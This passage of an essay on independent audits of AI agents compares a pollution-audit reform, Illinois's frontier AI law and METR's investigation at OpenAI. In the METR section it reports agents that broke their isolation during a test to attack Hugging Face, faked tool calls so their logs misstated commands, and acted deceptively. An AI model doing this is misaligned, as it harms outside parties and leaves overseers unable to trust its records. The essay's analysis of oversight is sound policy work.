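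- people who move between the industry and audit firms, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period;
- accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" hold the audit firms themselves to a standard.

The last idea is modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which can revoke an audit firm's registration. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An appendix covers the risks of having the audited company pay, and the alternatives. The way auditors were paid was one of the four things that changed in Gujarat.

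The paper also defines four assurance levels, according to how much an auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, which the paper says nobody can yet do. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for such work. Under the accountants' code, this would be a self-interest threat. It's a reason to examine the proposals closely, especially since the paper recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules.

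Two existing standards cover parts of this. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate concerns a company's procedures, so a shop could earn one while its agent kept giving refunds to customers who had only asked about a parcel.

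Published research on AI audits falls far short of these proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that deal with how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and with their surroundings. Audits of these interactions suit agents, whose faults often arise between the model, its memory and its tools. In aviation, such audits require an independent external auditor, an established standard, and tests of the whole system. Most of the 58 documents lack an independent external auditor, and nearly 75% of the audits take an internal approach. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.

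The review is better evidence about the literature than about the audits companies undergo today, because about two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying one, and the researchers searched for them in November 2024. Davis and colleagues found that who took part in audits depended heavily on knowledge and on access, for example to datasets and model parameters, which may help explain why insiders do so much of the auditing. An audit can therefore lack independence because nobody outside the company had the knowledge or access to carry it out.

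### What laws and promises require

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring large frontier AI developers to bring in an independent auditor every year. The requirement, part of its 2026 frontier AI law, SB 315, starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits.

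The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the fee is the only financial interest allowed between the two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the fee can't depend on the result. In Gujarat, plants could pay for a favourable report and refuse to pay for a bad one, and the Illinois rule prohibits that. But the auditor knows that a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire someone else next year.

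The access rules look stronger. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. Developers and auditors will probably disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", since a developer could argue that an auditor can check its procedures without seeing any agent's trajectories.

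The auditor doesn't control what the public learns. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer publishes a "high-level summary" of the report on its own website within 30 days. An accurate summary could still leave out the finding a customer would most want to read.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that it covers the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations and the internal controls behind it. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit of compliance with only one section, on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under either reading, the audit examines a company's practices, and the auditor has no duty to find out why an agent took a particular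 action. The law covers only the developers of the most capable models, so a business that builds an agent on one of those models wouldn't need an audit.

Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, would have given someone other than the developer a say in who can audit AI. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which people could report misconduct. But neither bill by itself would have stopped a developer from choosing the most lenient eligible auditor, which is roughly what happened in Gujarat.

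In the European Union, most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment software, check their own compliance, which the Act calls internal control. For biometric systems, a provider that fully follows the EU's harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation and has access to the training and test data. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. It issues or refuses a certificate and doesn't explain individual decisions. These duties, like the logging duty for the same systems, don't apply until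 December 2027 at the earliest.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as a way for the companies to police themselves.

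An embedded evaluator could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, including decisions a company makes before writing anything down. But the evaluator would work every day with the people whose conduct they are judging, which is why the accountants' code lists familiarity as a threat. A company could also keep these promises by choosing an evaluator who never embarrasses it, unless the promises specify who selects the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without permission.

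### METR's six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation of agents' conduct, rather than a company's procedures, shows how such terms work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident.

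METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and they answered seven agreed questions. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

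The main records OpenAI supplied were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. After a first visit of two days, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps. OpenAI then invited them back twice and provided a fuller set. The investigators estimated that the final transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board during the week of the attack. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing in the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

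Agents had faked tool calls in more than 7% of these transcripts, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It found no transcript that an agent had successfully edited afterwards, but couldn't rule this out. The kind of outside witness that protects a log from a company's staff wouldn't have helped with the faked commands, because they were false when the software first recorded them.

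Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR's agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second review by the same model suggested that the first had been too harsh.

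METR saw no evidence that the analysis agents had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It tried to check their findings by hand but admits that it often had to defer to the agents. This problem arises when an auditor shares a model with the system it audits, though here METR told its readers about it. Using another company's model would have reduced the overlap, but OpenAI might not have wanted its agents' raw reasoning sent to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that concern, but it might have been less capable.

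METR couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, as quoted by readers on the forum LessWrong, states that neither METR nor, according to OpenAI, OpenAI's own researchers could query this model. METR could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but it couldn't remove an instruction or a message and see whether the model would still have joined the attack. METR's account of the agents' reasoning is therefore a well-documented lead, for the same reason that the refund agent's stated reason would be a lead.

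The scope excluded several important questions, including what happened after 13 July, how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, and whether its planned remedies would work. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain some of the behaviour, but METR could not pursue this. Yet according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that investigations of serious incidents should examine how training and deployment produced the agents' motives.

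OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions the report describes. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's emphasis and tone.

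METR writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows that an auditor that refuses a fee still depends on the developer, which can decide not to invite it back.

Some LessWrong readers concluded that the investigation should not be called independent, and one called for investigators to have the powers and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Another replied that the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points seem fair. Three outsiders read raw records and published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But the company under investigation set the dates, supplied the evidence and approved what METR could disclose.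 The table compares these terms with those of the reformed system in Gujarat and the forthcoming one in Illinois.

| | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois, from 2028 | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | A central pool | The developer | Nobody, but OpenAI gave free use of its models |
| What access did the auditor have? | Its own measurements at the plant | All materials reasonably necessary | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
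| Who controlled publication? | The auditor reported to the regulator | The developer publishes a summary | METR published, and OpenAI could redact |
| What did the audit examine? | Pollution | The developer's practices | The agents' conduct |
| Did anyone check the auditor's work? | Yes, 20% of readings | No routine second check | No routine second check |

### Too few auditors, and too expensive

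Cooling-off periods and random assignment are hard to apply because few people can audit AI agents, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or hope to. A strict cooling-off period would exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates. Random assignment does little to protect independence if only three firms are qualified and two of them are busy.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. A person who knows how to preserve evidence doesn't also have to understand reinforcement learning. A scheme could also begin with the part of the Gujarat reform that needs the fewest firms, the re-examination of a random sample of cases. Two firms would be enough, because each could re-examine the other's cases. They might learn to go easy on each other, but this would be harder if a public body chose the cases and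 employed a few reviewers of its own.

Cost is a related objection. METR's $400,000 of model use comes to about $300 per transcript, but it also paid for experiments, and the transcripts were extremely long. A six-step refund trajectory would cost far less to examine. If a person needs 15 minutes to read one in full, a random sample of 200 would take 50 hours. A large shop could afford that, but a small one might reasonably decide that auditing its agent's refunds isn't worth the money.

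A company shouldn't buy an audit for less than the work costs. In Gujarat, audits bought this way produced reports based on little measurement. Those reports were probably worse than none, because they gave the regulator false assurance that dirty plants were clean. A law that requires audits but leaves the price to competition could easily create the same market for AI audits.

### Secrets and model weights

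Developers also object that every outsider with access is a security risk. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A capable agent's raw reasoning might also help a competitor train its own agent.

But most audits of an agent's decision don't need a copy of the weights. An auditor can rerun the refund agent without the memory note by sending the model a modified history and reading the reply, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's visit shows that a developer can arrange this within weeks when it wants to. The developer must also keep the model usable by an auditor. OpenAI did not do this for the model that had carried out most of the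 attack, though it could have kept the model isolated and let the investigators query it under supervision.

Davis and colleagues point to the access auditors and regulators get in other industries that have trade secrets. Regulators get full access to the audited systems under an international audit programme for medical devices, and auditors of company IT systems routinely see internal reports and performance data.

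Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This deserves more caution, because if the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor again relies on the audited party's account, including its omissions. Summaries would be much safer if the auditor could choose some of the originals at random and read them on site.

### Outsiders who stop being outsiders

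An auditor who starts out independent may not stay that way. The people who evaluate models and the people who build them often know one another, and some move from one job to the other. A developer can also reward a cooperative auditor without paying anything, by offering early access and interesting data. The best evidence of this pressure is METR's own account of its work, for which it had no fee at stake.

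Rotation and cooling-off periods should help a little, but Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant. Removing the developer's control over the next engagement would probably help more. A regulator or an industry fund could appoint the investigators after a serious incident, pay them from a levy on all developers, and give them the right to publish after a fixed period for correcting errors and removing secrets. A developer could still benefit from a lenient report, but a random check could catch that. The public body could also be captured, especially if it recruited from the same companies, so somebody would still have to publish how often its auditors' findings were upheld on review.

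### Audits that reassure without testing anything

An audit can also do harm by making people trust a system that nobody has tested. The Illinois audit carries some of this risk because the developer writes its own framework, and an auditor could truthfully certify that the developer had fully followed a weak one. A customer who read "independently audited" might assume that someone had examined what the developer's agents do.

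Legal liability can push auditors in the same direction. NTIA reports one commenter's view that if auditors can be held liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely answer whether the company has a refund policy, but the answer reveals almost nothing about the agent. NTIA itself recommends that auditors disclose the scope and method of their work. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. An audit of the refund agent would then expire when the shop changed the model, and perhaps when the agent's memory had grown by a set amount.

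A more direct remedy is to test the auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat because the colleges could measure the pollution again. The test is easy to run with an agent's records. Whoever appoints the auditor could put 30 refunds already known to be faulty among the cases for review. An auditor who approved everything would find none. One who found 24 would have a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%, but only for the kinds of fault that were planted.
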